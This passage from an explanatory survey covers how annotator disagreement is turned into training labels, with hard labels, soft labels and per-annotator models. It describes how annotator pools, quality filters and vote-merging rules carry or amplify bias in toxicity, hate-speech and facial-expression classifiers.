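# Annotator disagreement in training labels: bias, overinterpretation and high-stakes use

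## How annotator disagreement becomes a training label

Software that classifies text, voices or faces usually learns from examples labelled by people, called annotators. Annotators often disagree about emotion, intent or toxicity in the same item. Developers long treated this disagreement as noise and kept one answer per item. Many datasets now keep every annotator's answer, and researchers train models to predict the distribution of answers, for example 60% anger, 20% sadness and 20% neutral. But the retained answers can carry the annotators' prejudices into the model, and a user can mistake the share of annotators who chose anger for the probability that the message's writer was angry.

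Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation teams. They describe four stages of annotation. A team first selects the data and writes guidelines that define the labels. It then recruits and trains annotators, who label the items, often with several people labeling each one. Next, it checks the labels' quality, most often by measuring how much the annotators agree. Finally, in a step called adjudication, it decides which labels enter the finished dataset, and must either keep every annotator's label or merge them. Some of the interviewees believed that items in their data were genuinely ambiguous but still had to give each one a single label, because the next step of their project required it.

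### Three ways to use the votes

Suppose five annotators read the same message. Three choose anger, one chooses sadness and one chooses neutral.

The traditional solution is a hard label, which gives each item one class, usually the one that most annotators chose. The message is labeled "anger", or (1, 0, 0) in the form a training program uses. This discards the other two votes, so the message gets the same label as one that all five annotators called angry.

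A soft label is the share of votes that each class received, here (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Training then works as it does with hard labels. The model predicts a probability for each class, a formula (the loss) measures how far the prediction is from the label, and the program adjusts the model to make the loss smaller. The usual formula is cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ q log p

Here q is the label, p is the prediction, log is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over the classes. If the model predicts (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the loss against the soft label is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.2 log 0.2), or about 0.95. A more confident prediction of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) gives 1.26. Against the hard label, the more confident prediction has the lower loss.

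| Prediction (anger, sadness, neutral) | Loss against hard label (1, 0, 0) | Loss against soft label (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.11 | 1.26 |
| (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) | 0.01 | 2.13 |

No prediction can have a cross-entropy below 0.95 against the soft label. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that cross-entropy is the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of the votes, which measures how spread out they are. It is 0.95 in this example, and the model can't change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q log(q/p), which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. For the prediction (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) it is 0.31, which brings the cross-entropy to 1.26.

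The same effect appears in individual training steps. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for each class is p − q, and training moves the scores in the opposite direction. When the model predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the soft label gives a gradient of (0.3, −0.15, −0.15), so the next step lowers the score for anger and raises the other two. The hard label gives (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05), so the next step makes the model even more confident in anger.

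A developer can also train on individual votes instead of fractions. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) drew one vote at random for each item on every pass through the data, so the example message would count as anger in about three passes out of five. They proved that the expected loss is identical to the soft-label loss. On CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with many human votes on each, both methods reached a cross-entropy of 0.51 against the annotators' vote shares, compared with 0.73 for majority-vote training (lower is better). With only five votes per photograph, drawing votes did slightly better than soft labels (0.56 against 0.59). The benefit therefore depends on keeping the votes, in either form, and matching them to the right items. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shuffled the vote distributions among the photographs, accuracy fell to 12%.

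A per-annotator model predicts each annotator's label separately, typically with one output per annotator. For the example message, its five outputs should be anger, anger, anger, sadness and neutral. Dividing the count of each label by five gives the soft label. The model can also learn patterns that can't be seen in vote shares, such as that the fourth annotator tends to read complaints as sad.

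In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani and colleagues (2021) built a model of this kind. A shared language model turns the text into a list of numbers, and a small classifier for each annotator turns those numbers into that person's predicted label. Most annotators see only part of a dataset, so the loss counts only the labels that exist. They tested the model on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which a pool of 18 people had labelled for hate speech. The majority vote of its predicted labels matched the real majority with an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, of 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Training took 22.3 minutes, compared with 20.5 for the majority-label model.

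Their results on an emotion dataset with 82 annotators were weaker. The per-annotator model outperformed the ordinary one on only two of six emotions, and 29 of the annotators had contributed fewer than 1,000 labels each, too few for their classifiers to learn much from. Without those 29, it did better on four of the six, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. For pools of thousands of annotators, *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, describes a more efficient design that represents each annotator by a short list of numbers and feeds it into one shared model.

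### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement is error, which happens when annotators get tired, misread the text or click the wrong box. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who accepts the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects it when shown it again. Such errors may be common, since Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

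Annotators also disagree when their instructions are unclear. If the guidelines do not cover cities that stand for governments, one annotator may mark "Berlin" in "Berlin decided" as a place and another may mark it as an organisation. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives this example and another in which the item itself is ambiguous. Whether a slur that its targets have reclaimed is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the text alone does not reveal. Better guidelines would resolve the disagreement about Berlin but not the one about the slur.

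The remaining source of disagreement is the annotators themselves. People with different experience, culture or values can honestly disagree about the same text, even when the text and instructions are clear. Members of a community label gang-related language differently from academic annotators, according to work that Xu and Jurgens review, and moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. The effect depends on the task. For word similarity, for instance, demographic attributes do not consistently explain annotators' choices.

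Chew and colleagues write the error in a recorded label as β + ρ + σ, where β is due to the item's difficulty, ρ to the annotator's stable tendency and σ to a passing lapse. For subjective tasks, they let the true label differ between annotators. Separating a tendency from a lapse requires asking the same person to label the same item twice, and few teams do. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers reporting such a check, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research.

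The soft label shows none of this. It is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) whether the one neutral vote was a considered reading or a slip. If it was a slip, leaving it out gives (0.75, 0.25, 0). If the guidelines never said whether to mark every emotion or only the strongest, the annotators who chose anger and those who chose sadness may not have disagreed.

The share of recorded disagreement that is real varies by dataset. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, annotators gave identical answers for between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted answers that could both be right as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective. Error played a smaller part in two sets of preference data, in which people judge a chatbot's answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S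 and Plank, 2025) reports that over 30% of the examples in these sets contained disagreement, and that pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces many of these disagreements to taste, the format of an answer, or whether and how the chatbot should have refused.

### The case for keeping disagreement

The term "human label variation" comes from Plank (2022), *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, though the idea is older. It refers to plausible differences between annotators' labels, as opposed to errors. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. Plank argues that assuming one true label does damage at every stage, from the data to the models trained on it and the tests used to compare those models. To resolve variation, researchers either take a vote, which allows only one answer, or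 discard the contested items, which wastes data and can make models worse.

Majority voting also discards minority readings, which in the example come from two annotators in five. If those two belong to a group that is small in the annotator pool, their readings may be discarded every time, however well they know the subject. Davani and colleagues make this point about annotators with lived experience of the communities under discussion, who are scarce on general crowd-work platforms. They also object that, because different annotators see different items, majority labels can contradict each other even when each annotator is consistent. For example, one majority may label a phrase hateful while another accepts the same phrase in the next post.

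Training on (1, 0, 0) also produces false certainty, because the model gets its best score by being certain, whether the annotators split 3–2 or were unanimous. Singh and colleagues at Microsoft take the argument furthest. They hold that when annotators legitimately disagree, the vote distribution is itself the correct target and any single label distorts it.

They tested soft against hard labels on three datasets, training small classifiers on top of fixed, pretrained models. On ChaosNLI, where 100 annotators per item judged whether one sentence follows from another, soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3%. On ratings of politeness and on hard-to-classify photographs, accuracy did not change significantly. The divergence between the models' predictions and the annotators' vote shares fell on all three datasets. Their abstract gives an average reduction of 32%, but the scores they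 list give reductions of 13% for ChaosNLI, 16% for politeness and 32% for the photographs. A reduction is to be expected, since only the soft-label models were trained on the vote shares. The accuracy gain on ChaosNLI is more informative, and it fits a result in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), where soft labels helped more on an ambiguous set of images than on ordinary handwritten digits.

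*Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026) reports a trade-off between hard and soft labels on 1,677 sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, labelled by three annotators. Hard labels gave a better F1 score (0.616 against 0.589 for plain vote shares), while soft labels gave predictions closer to the annotators' votes (a cross-entropy of 0.577 against 0.681). These figures come from a single training run on one book, so the gap in F1 may not mean much. Still, a developer could reasonably choose hard labels to get the best yes-or-no answers, or soft labels to get predictions that reflect how the annotators voted.

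One objection is that someone usually has to make a single decision, as when a court issues a ruling. Xu and colleagues answer that courts also publish dissenting opinions, and that a system can give one answer and still record the readings it rejected. They regard preserving human variation as an end in itself, whatever its effect on accuracy. Cost is a harder objection to answer, because collecting several votes per item costs more than collecting one. Singh and colleagues concede that data of this kind is scarce, though they blame much of the scarcity on the habit of collecting single labels.

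### How GoEmotions was built

GoEmotions, a widely used emotion dataset, shows how much labels depend on the rule for merging votes. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) describe collecting about 58,000 English comments from Reddit in *GoEmotions*. Their 82 annotators, all native English speakers from India, saw each comment without its author, its forum or the conversation around it. They marked the emotions they thought the writer had expressed, choosing one or more from a list of 27, or "neutral". Their instructions were to choose neutral if they were not certain of any emotion, so a neutral vote can mean that the annotator saw no emotion or couldn't tell.

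The team had already filtered the list for agreement. It considered 56 categories and dropped those that annotators rarely chose, confused with similar ones or found hard to detect in text, according to Google Research's *GoEmotions* announcement.

Three annotators labelled each comment. If no two agreed on any emotion, two more annotators labelled it. For training, Demszky and colleagues deleted every label that only one annotator had chosen and kept the comments that still had at least one label, 93% of the total. They also released all the individual ratings, including those for the roughly 4,000 comments without agreement, so other researchers can build soft labels or per-annotator models from them. According to the blog post *Agree not to Disagree*, all of a comment's annotators chose exactly the same emotions in only 13.6% of cases.

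Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, follows the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" through the procedure. One annotator chose excitement and joy, another approval and relief, a third admiration, a fourth gratitude, and the fifth approval and desire. Only approval received two votes, so it became the comment's "ground truth" emotion, although three of the five annotators had not chosen it.

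Other rules would label this comment differently. A strict majority rule would leave it with no label. Ohman and Koufakou's hard labels, which count an emotion as present if anyone chose it, would give it seven emotions. A soft label would record 0.4 for approval and 0.2 for each of the other six. These values add up to 1.6 because annotators could choose more than one emotion. A model for such data treats each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question.

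Kucharski also held out each annotator in turn and scored them against the consensus, which most matched poorly. The model that Demszky and colleagues trained on the consensus labels reached an F1 of only 0.46, but it still scored higher than 87% of the annotators whose votes had produced those labels. Kucharski argues that such a model at best learns the researchers' rule for combining votes.

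## Whose judgements the labels carry

Soft labels preserve minority readings that a majority vote would delete. They also preserve the make-up of the annotator pool (who voted on the dataset and what share of the votes each person cast). If one group casts most of the votes, its habits dominate the labels, and a model that learns the labels well also learns those habits.

### The soft label as a weighted average

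Divide the pool into groups. For a text x and a possible label y, the soft label to expect is

q(y|x) = Σ w_g p_g(y|x)

Here w_g is group g's share of the votes, p_g(y|x) is the probability that a member of the group gives x the label y, and the sum runs over the groups. The formula is a weighted average and holds whatever the reason the groups differ. A researcher can define the groups by race, age or politics, or by an attitude that nobody asked the annotators about.

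Suppose annotators decide whether a phrase from a dialect is toxic. Group A casts 80% of the votes and flags the phrase 50% of the time. Group B casts 20% and flags it 10% of the time. The expected label is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. If the two groups cast equal numbers of votes, it would be 0.30.

A model that fits this label well gives the phrase a score of about 0.42, so it reproduces both the weights and the habits behind the label. Training corrects neither, because the loss measures only the distance from q.

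Suppose that both groups flag the same remark in standard English 10% of the time. The label's bias against the dialect is then the difference between that rate and the rate at which annotators flag the dialect version as toxic.

| Votes from A / B | Dialect phrase | Same remark in standard English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20% / 80% | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
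| 0% / 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

A model trained on the first pool reproduces a gap of about 0.32. This is bias preservation: the group difference in the model's outputs is about as large as in the labels. (The difference can also grow on the way from labels to decisions, which the next section takes up.)

Nobody can infer the makeup of the annotator pool from the figure of 0.42 or from the equal-weight figure of 0.30. For example, 0.42 results if every annotator flags the phrase 42% of the time, but also if half the pool flags it 74% of the time and the other half 10%.

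Someone inspecting a single item learns even less, because most items receive only a few votes. If five votes come at random from the first pool, there is a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power) that none comes from group B. With three votes, the chance is 51%. Over many similar items, this variation averages out and the model still learns 0.42.

A per-annotator model retains more information because it learns each person's habits separately. If the dataset also records which group each annotator belongs to, a developer can use the model to estimate each p_g. But averaging the model's outputs over the original annotators gives 0.42 again.

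### Who casts the votes

The weight w_g is a share of votes, so annotators who label more items have more influence. In the Gab hate-speech dataset, which Davani and colleagues used to test their per-annotator model, 18 annotators supplied about 4,800 labels each. In a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators, each supplied 40 labels on average. One unusual annotator can therefore shift the Gab labels noticeably but hardly affects the sentiment labels.

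In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) used both datasets to measure how well majority labels match individual annotators' labels. For each annotator they computed Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sets of labels are identical and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. On the label "disgust" in GoEmotions, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. In the sentiment dataset, more than 450 annotators also fell below 0.3. For "joy" in GoEmotions, the majority label matched most annotators about equally well.

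A low kappa may only mean that an annotator was careless, so Prabhakaran and colleagues also compared demographic groups, which they could do only for the sentiment data. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label, compared with 0.37 for Black annotators, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Differences by gender and politics were not significant. Moderates averaged 0.42, conservatives 0.40 and liberals 0.38.

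The racial gap is small compared with the spread within each group, which had a standard deviation of about 0.26. The published test also implies 2,390 observations, more than the number of annotators, which is a reason for some caution about the significance level. The result supports the view that pooled labels can fit one group better than another, but it comes from a single task and doesn't show how common or large the effect is.

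Repeating the comparison elsewhere requires data that developers rarely release. Prabhakaran and colleagues write that most datasets contain only the final label. Some add the vote shares, others give each anonymous annotator's labels, and a few also describe the annotators' backgrounds. Without those descriptions, a user can't estimate w_g or p_g for any demographic group.

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how often papers describe their annotators. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at the main language-processing venues between 2018 and 2025.

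| Detail about annotators | Tasks reporting it, 2018–2021 | Tasks reporting it, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Race was not among the categories. Papers gave practical details far more often, reporting the source of the annotators for 90.4% of tasks and the number of items for 86.0%. They reported the annotators' command of the language they were judging for only 24.0%. Over the period, the share of tasks that used crowd workers fell from 46.7% to 25.0%, while the share that used other specified groups, such as students, experts or hired assistants, rose from 32.2% to 53.1%. Papers usually gave too little information to tell how the annotators' views or backgrounds changed.

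These percentages are approximate. The language model's answers matched a human-checked sample 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human readers matched each other (79.2%). That sample contained no task that reported political orientation, so the figures for politics are the least tested. Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers that mention annotation in their titles or abstracts, and they warn that reporting may be worse in other papers. But many of the tasks, such as rating the fluency of a translation, have little to do with identity. Papers on subjective topics, including hate speech and sentiment, reported demographics somewhat more often, but their reporting was no better overall.

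As an example of thorough reporting, Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce the description of a 2023 dataset by Haber and colleagues. Fourteen people labelled 15,000 online comments, mostly in Southeast Asian languages, for attacks. Ten of the annotators were women, eleven were Indonesian, and none was older than 39. Users can learn from this description, but not from the labels themselves, that the dataset contains no judgements from older people.

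### How quality filters change the pool

The weights can change again after a team has collected the votes, if it removes annotators it suspects of clicking through without reading. Many filters flag annotators whose answers differ from everyone else's. Suppose a team hires 80 annotators from group A and 20 from group B, who all label the same number of items, and then drops the 10 who agree least with the rest. If all 10 come from group B, that group's share of the votes falls from 20% to 11%, and the expected label for the dialect phrase rises from 0.42 to 0.46.

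Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether such filters correctly identify spammers. The test requires data that still includes the spammers' answers, and only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable. In one, DICES-350, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and the dataset's creators had classed 19 of the raters as spammers. The other is a survey in which 207 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, answered 16 questions about their work. It included 40 spammers.

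Fleisig and colleagues scored every annotator with three methods. The first was the annotator's average kappa with the other annotators. The second, CrowdTruth, also measures agreement but allows for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is a statistical model that estimates how often a person gives the true answer rather than following a spamming habit. They then removed the lowest scorers, a few more each time.

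On the survey, no method at any setting sorted spammers from genuine annotators more accurately than removing nobody. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa improved on removing nobody, and worked best when they removed only 2–4% of annotators. Removing more annotators generally reduced the variety of answers, and CrowdTruth reduced it fastest. When more than about 5% of annotators were removed, the average ratings also moved away from those of the genuine annotators.

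The filters failed because they rely on spammers answering at random. In these datasets, most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. A person who always picks the most common answer agrees with others more often than a careful annotator with an unusual view does. When Fleisig and colleagues added artificial spammers, all three methods caught those who answered at random. Kappa and CrowdTruth missed those who always gave the most common answer, and MACE caught them on DICES-350 but not on the survey.

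Fleisig and colleagues conclude that teams should remove fewer than 5% of annotators on the basis of their labels, and should also use other evidence, such as time spent or answers to questions with a known solution. The threshold is based on only two datasets, and the spammer labels came from other teams' checks, which may contain mistakes. The study shows that filters can remove dissenters, but it measured variety of opinion and did not track demographic groups. Whether the dissenters come mainly from one group will depend on the task.

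### Annotators' attitudes and African American English

Differences in how annotators label toxic language are partly systematic, so they do not fully cancel out over a large pool as random differences would. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then answer questionnaires about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five contained swear words, and five were harmless posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans but not limited to them.

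Annotators who scored higher on a standard scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). More conservative annotators did too (−0.44). Annotators with higher scores for racist beliefs also tended to rate posts in African American English as more racist, but this correlation was much weaker (0.09).

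A second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, came closer to ordinary annotation. Conservative annotators again rated posts in African American English as more racist, and this time also as more offensive. The difference was largest for posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

Sap and colleagues found no significant difference by annotator race in either study, though they had expected White annotators to find the dialect more offensive than Black annotators did. If groups A and B in the dialect example above differ in attitudes and not in race, balancing the annotator pool by race could leave the label at 0.42.

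Sap and colleagues also compared the annotators' ratings with scores from Perspective, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, the detector's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low. The difference just missed the usual level of significance (p = 0.056), and they call the comparison a pilot. The comparison used the detector as it was in 2021 and can't establish that Perspective's training labels caused the pattern.

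### Stereotypes in hate-speech labels and classifiers

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues examined more closely how annotators' judgements pass into models. Their three studies covered individual annotators, majority labels and trained classifiers. They used the social psychology theory that people judge social groups mainly by warmth (friendliness) and competence (capability).

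In the first study, 857 American adults, about half Democrats and half Republicans, rated the competence and warmth of the typical member of eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and liberals. They then labelled 56 posts that mentioned these groups. The researchers had chosen posts from the Gab dataset that its original annotators disagreed about. Participants found more hate speech against groups they considered more competent. Each extra point of perceived competence on the eight-point scale went with 3% more hate labels, or about 23% more from one end of the scale to the other. Each point also went with roughly 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other annotators. Perceived warmth had no significant effect.

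The second study used the finished Gab dataset, whose annotators had not rated the groups, so Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured stereotypes in language instead. They used numerical representations of words, learned from Wikipedia, to calculate how close each group's name was to lists of words for warmth and competence. Annotators agreed more about posts that mentioned groups with high scores, as in the first study. But posts about "competent" groups were less likely to have a majority label of hate speech, the opposite of the first result.

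The annotator pool may explain the reversal. The Gab annotators were psychology students who had trained with a manual and passed a test, and most were young, educated and liberal. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that this made them more alert to attacks on marginalised groups. They also suggest an explanation without annotator bias, which is that the first study used seven posts about each group, whereas real posts on Gab may contain more hatred of groups that people stereotype as incompetent. The second study can't separate the two explanations, so it is weaker evidence of prejudice in labels than the first.

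In the third study, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the majority labels, 100 times each. All three wrongly flagged harmless posts more often when the posts mentioned groups with low scores for warmth or competence. For the classifier built on the language model BERT, each additional point of competence was associated with 20.3% fewer false alarms. The pattern for missed hate speech was inconsistent. The BERT classifier missed it more often for groups with low competence scores, while the classifier built on RoBERTa, a similar language model, missed it more often for groups with high scores.

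BERT and RoBERTa were trained on large amounts of text before they saw any labels, so their errors might come from that text rather than from the annotators. The third classifier, a support vector machine, learned only from word counts in the labelled posts. It had the same pattern of false alarms, though a weaker one for competence, so the posts and their labels must account for some of the pattern. These classifiers were modest even for their time, with F1 scores of 48, 48 and 35 out of 100, and current models may make fewer errors or different ones. Errors were also judged against the majority vote, so if the majority was prejudiced, a classifier that copied it would count as correct.

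A larger study has since shown that a group's labelling habits depend on whom the text attacks. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) analysed about 136,000 labels by more than 8,000 annotators on posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. For each of 1,950 combinations of an annotator trait and a target trait, they compared the labels of annotators with and without the annotator trait. The difference was statistically significant in 900 combinations (46%).

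The score for the direction of a difference is based only on the disagreements between the two sides. It is the number of cases in which the chosen group saw more hate, minus the number in which it saw less, divided by the total number of disagreements. The score runs from −1 to 1. Men generally saw less hate than others, but for posts about gay people their score was 0.74, which means that they saw more hate in about 87 of every 100 disagreements. Younger annotators generally saw less hate than others, and older annotators generally saw more.

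Annotators were sometimes less sensitive than others to attacks on their own group. Of the 29 traits that Giorgi and colleagues could test, 16 produced a significant difference. In ten of those cases, annotators saw more hate against people like themselves than other annotators did, and in six they saw less. There is no list of correct answers to compare either set of ratings with. Most differences across the study were mild, and with this much data even slight ones can be significant. Since no group is consistently more or less sensitive, changing the weights in the weighted average to reduce bias against one target may increase it for another.

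### Gender and perceived happiness

With hate speech, researchers can show that groups label differently but not which group is right. Photographs of faces allow a firmer test, because facial muscle movements provide a standard outside the emotion labels. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, used raised cheeks and pulled-up lip corners, which together define a smile in a common coding system. They call happiness labels unbiased if men and women with the same muscle movements are labelled "happy" equally often.

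Chen and Joo used a program called OpenFace to detect the movements. They first checked it against 24,600 photographs that human experts had coded and found it equally accurate for men and women. They then compared the labels on faces where it had detected both movements.

| Dataset | Origin | Men labelled happy | Women labelled happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | laboratory | 83.8% | 77.1% |
| CFD | laboratory | 88.4% | 89.0% |
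| ExpW | web | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| RAF-DB | web | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| AffectNet, labelled by people | web | 77.8% | 86.0% |
| AffectNet, labelled by a model | web | 90.7% | 93.4% |

The gap was significant in every web dataset but in neither laboratory dataset. It remained after Chen and Joo controlled for the strength of the movements, so broader smiles among the women don't explain it. For anger the gap reversed, with men receiving the label more often than women with the same muscle movements.

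Chen and Joo attribute the clean laboratory results to experts who vetted the images. But the laboratory sets have only 980 and 1,207 photographs, too few to rule out a gap of a few percentage points. Chen and Joo found no systematic difference by the race of the person photographed, but the datasets are a poor test of this because most of the faces are white.

The last row of the table covers faces labelled by a neural network trained on the human labels. The network reproduced the tendency to call women happy. Its gap was smaller than the human one for full smiles and larger for faces with neither movement.

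Chen and Joo also trained an image classifier on ExpW and tested it on laboratory photographs in which 36.3% of the men and 36.3% of the women were happy. It classified 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men as happy. They then changed labels at random until men and women with the same muscle movements were labelled happy equally often, and retrained the classifier. The gap fell from 5.7 percentage points to 0.5. The second training set also had equal numbers of men and women for each combination of movements, so the labels were not the only difference. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a model learns annotators' bias and applies it to new faces. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard design in 2021. Newer designs have since surpassed it, but any model that fits the same labels would tend to learn the gap too.

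### Would a more diverse pool solve the problem?

Recruiting a more varied pool of annotators can help, because it changes how much each group's judgements count towards the labels. A team can set these weights in advance. In Sap and colleagues' second study, every post went to two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators, so each group had a third of the votes. A varied pool also lets researchers measure differences between groups, which they can't do when a group is missing from the data.

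A developer who can't recruit again can reweight the existing votes. In the dialect example, counting each vote from group A as 0.625 and each from group B as 2.5 gives the groups equal influence and moves the expected label to 0.30. Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because half of the result now depends on 20 votes. By a standard formula from survey statistics, 100 votes with these weights give about the same precision as 64 unweighted votes.

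Someone must also decide how to weight the groups, and no formula can determine which weights are right. If the annotator pool mirrors the population, a group that makes up 5% of the population gets 5% of the votes, even on posts that attack that group or use its dialect. Weighting all groups equally gives that group more influence than its share of the population would. Sap and colleagues leave open whose perspective a toxicity detector should represent, and advise developers to consider everyone the system will affect.

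A weighted average lies between the lowest and highest rates in the pool, whatever the weights. If group A flags the dialect phrase 50% of the time and group B 40%, every mixture of the two gives a label between 0.40 and 0.50. Recruiting more people with the same prejudice measures it more precisely but doesn't remove it. In RAF-DB, about 40 annotators judged each face, far more than in most datasets, and smiling women still received the label "happy" more often than smiling men. Chen and Joo did not compare male and female annotators, so it is unknown whether a different balance of the two would have narrowed the gap. In the first study by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, participants came from a sample that matched the American population in age, gender, ethnicity and politics, and their stereotypes still predicted their labels.

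In the face data, measuring muscle movements revealed the annotators' shared bias and helped reduce it. Chen and Joo trained a model to treat faces with the same movements alike, regardless of their labels, and the gap between men and women fell from 5.9 percentage points to 0.6. Toxicity and hate speech have no comparable physical measure, so a prejudice shared by all groups of annotators will look like agreement in their votes.

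Recruitment and reweighting also do nothing for people who were never asked, since a group with no votes still has none after any reweighting. Reweighting the votes of GoEmotions' Indian annotators cannot produce the judgements of American or British readers of the same comments. Groups with very few annotators are barely better off. In the sentiment dataset, Prabhakaran and colleagues had to leave out every group with fewer than 50 members, including two Middle Eastern annotators, four Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders and one non-binary person.

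Giorgi and colleagues tested whether a language model could stand in for missing annotators. They used Solar, an open model with 10.7 billion parameters. For each of the 136,000 human labels, they gave Solar the annotator's traits and asked it to judge the same post. The traits made little difference to its answers. Solar produced significant differences in only 65 of the 1,950 combinations, compared with 900 for the human annotators. In the 36 combinations where both showed a bias, the direction and strength of the model's bias were essentially unrelated to those of the human bias (a correlation of −0.11). Three other small models gave similar results.

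These models date from 2023 and 2024, and today's much larger ones may imitate people better. But even a good imitation needs checking against the votes of real members of the group, which the dataset lacks. A later section examines how well demographic traits predict labels.

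## When keeping disagreement increases or reduces bias

The make-up of the annotator pool determines how much bias the votes contain. That bias can grow or shrink when a developer turns the votes into labels, and again when someone turns the model's scores into decisions. Keeping the disagreement changes both steps and can increase or reduce the bias.

### Measuring amplification

Researchers usually measure bias amplification by subtracting the bias in the dataset's labels from the bias in a model's predictions. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), zero means that the predictions are exactly as biased as the labels, a positive number means that the model amplifies the bias, and a negative number means that it reduces the bias. A model that scores zero can still be unfair. In the dialect example, the labels had a gap of 0.32 between two versions of the same remark, and a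 model with the same gap in its outputs would score zero.

*Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, notes that this measure requires no position on whether groups should receive equal treatment, since it compares the model only with its own training data. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that the first version of the measure, from 2017, mixed different types of amplification and did not account for how common each group was in the data. They also advise researchers to report confidence intervals, because a model's fairness can change from one training run to the next.

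Amplification can be measured against the annotators' original votes or against the hard labels made from them. If majority voting has widened a gap between two groups, a model that copies the hard labels shows no amplification relative to those labels but a lot relative to the votes. The worked examples below use the votes as the baseline, so amplification is the gap in the final decisions minus the gap in the votes.

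### Fairness to annotators, authors and the people written about

A group difference can harm different people, and studies of "fairness" often measure different things under that name.

A model is fair to annotators if it matches the judgements of each group of annotators equally well. A toxicity detector whose labels match those of White annotators more often than those of Black annotators is unfair in this sense, even if it treats everyone's posts alike.

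Fairness to authors concerns the people whose texts the system judges. A detector is unfair to people who write in African American English if it removes their harmless posts more often than harmless posts in standard English.

Fairness to the people written about concerns the groups a text mentions or attacks. A detector that misses more insults aimed at disabled people than at others protects disabled people less, whoever wrote the insults.

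A change that helps one of these groups can harm another. If a platform removes posts at a lower toxicity score to catch more attacks on Muslims, it will also remove more harmless posts that mention Muslims, including posts by Muslims.

### Two examples with opposite results

Suppose two groups of authors write equally harmless posts, but 55% of annotators vote "toxic" on each post by the first group and 45% on each post by the second. The gap in the votes is 0.10.

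With many votes per post, a majority vote labels every post by the first group toxic and every post by the second group harmless. The gap grows from 0.10 to 1, an amplification of 0.90. A soft-label model gives the posts scores of 0.55 and 0.45, so the gap stays at 0.10 as long as people use the scores unchanged. If a platform removes everything that scores above 0.5, the gap grows to 1, just as it does with a majority vote.

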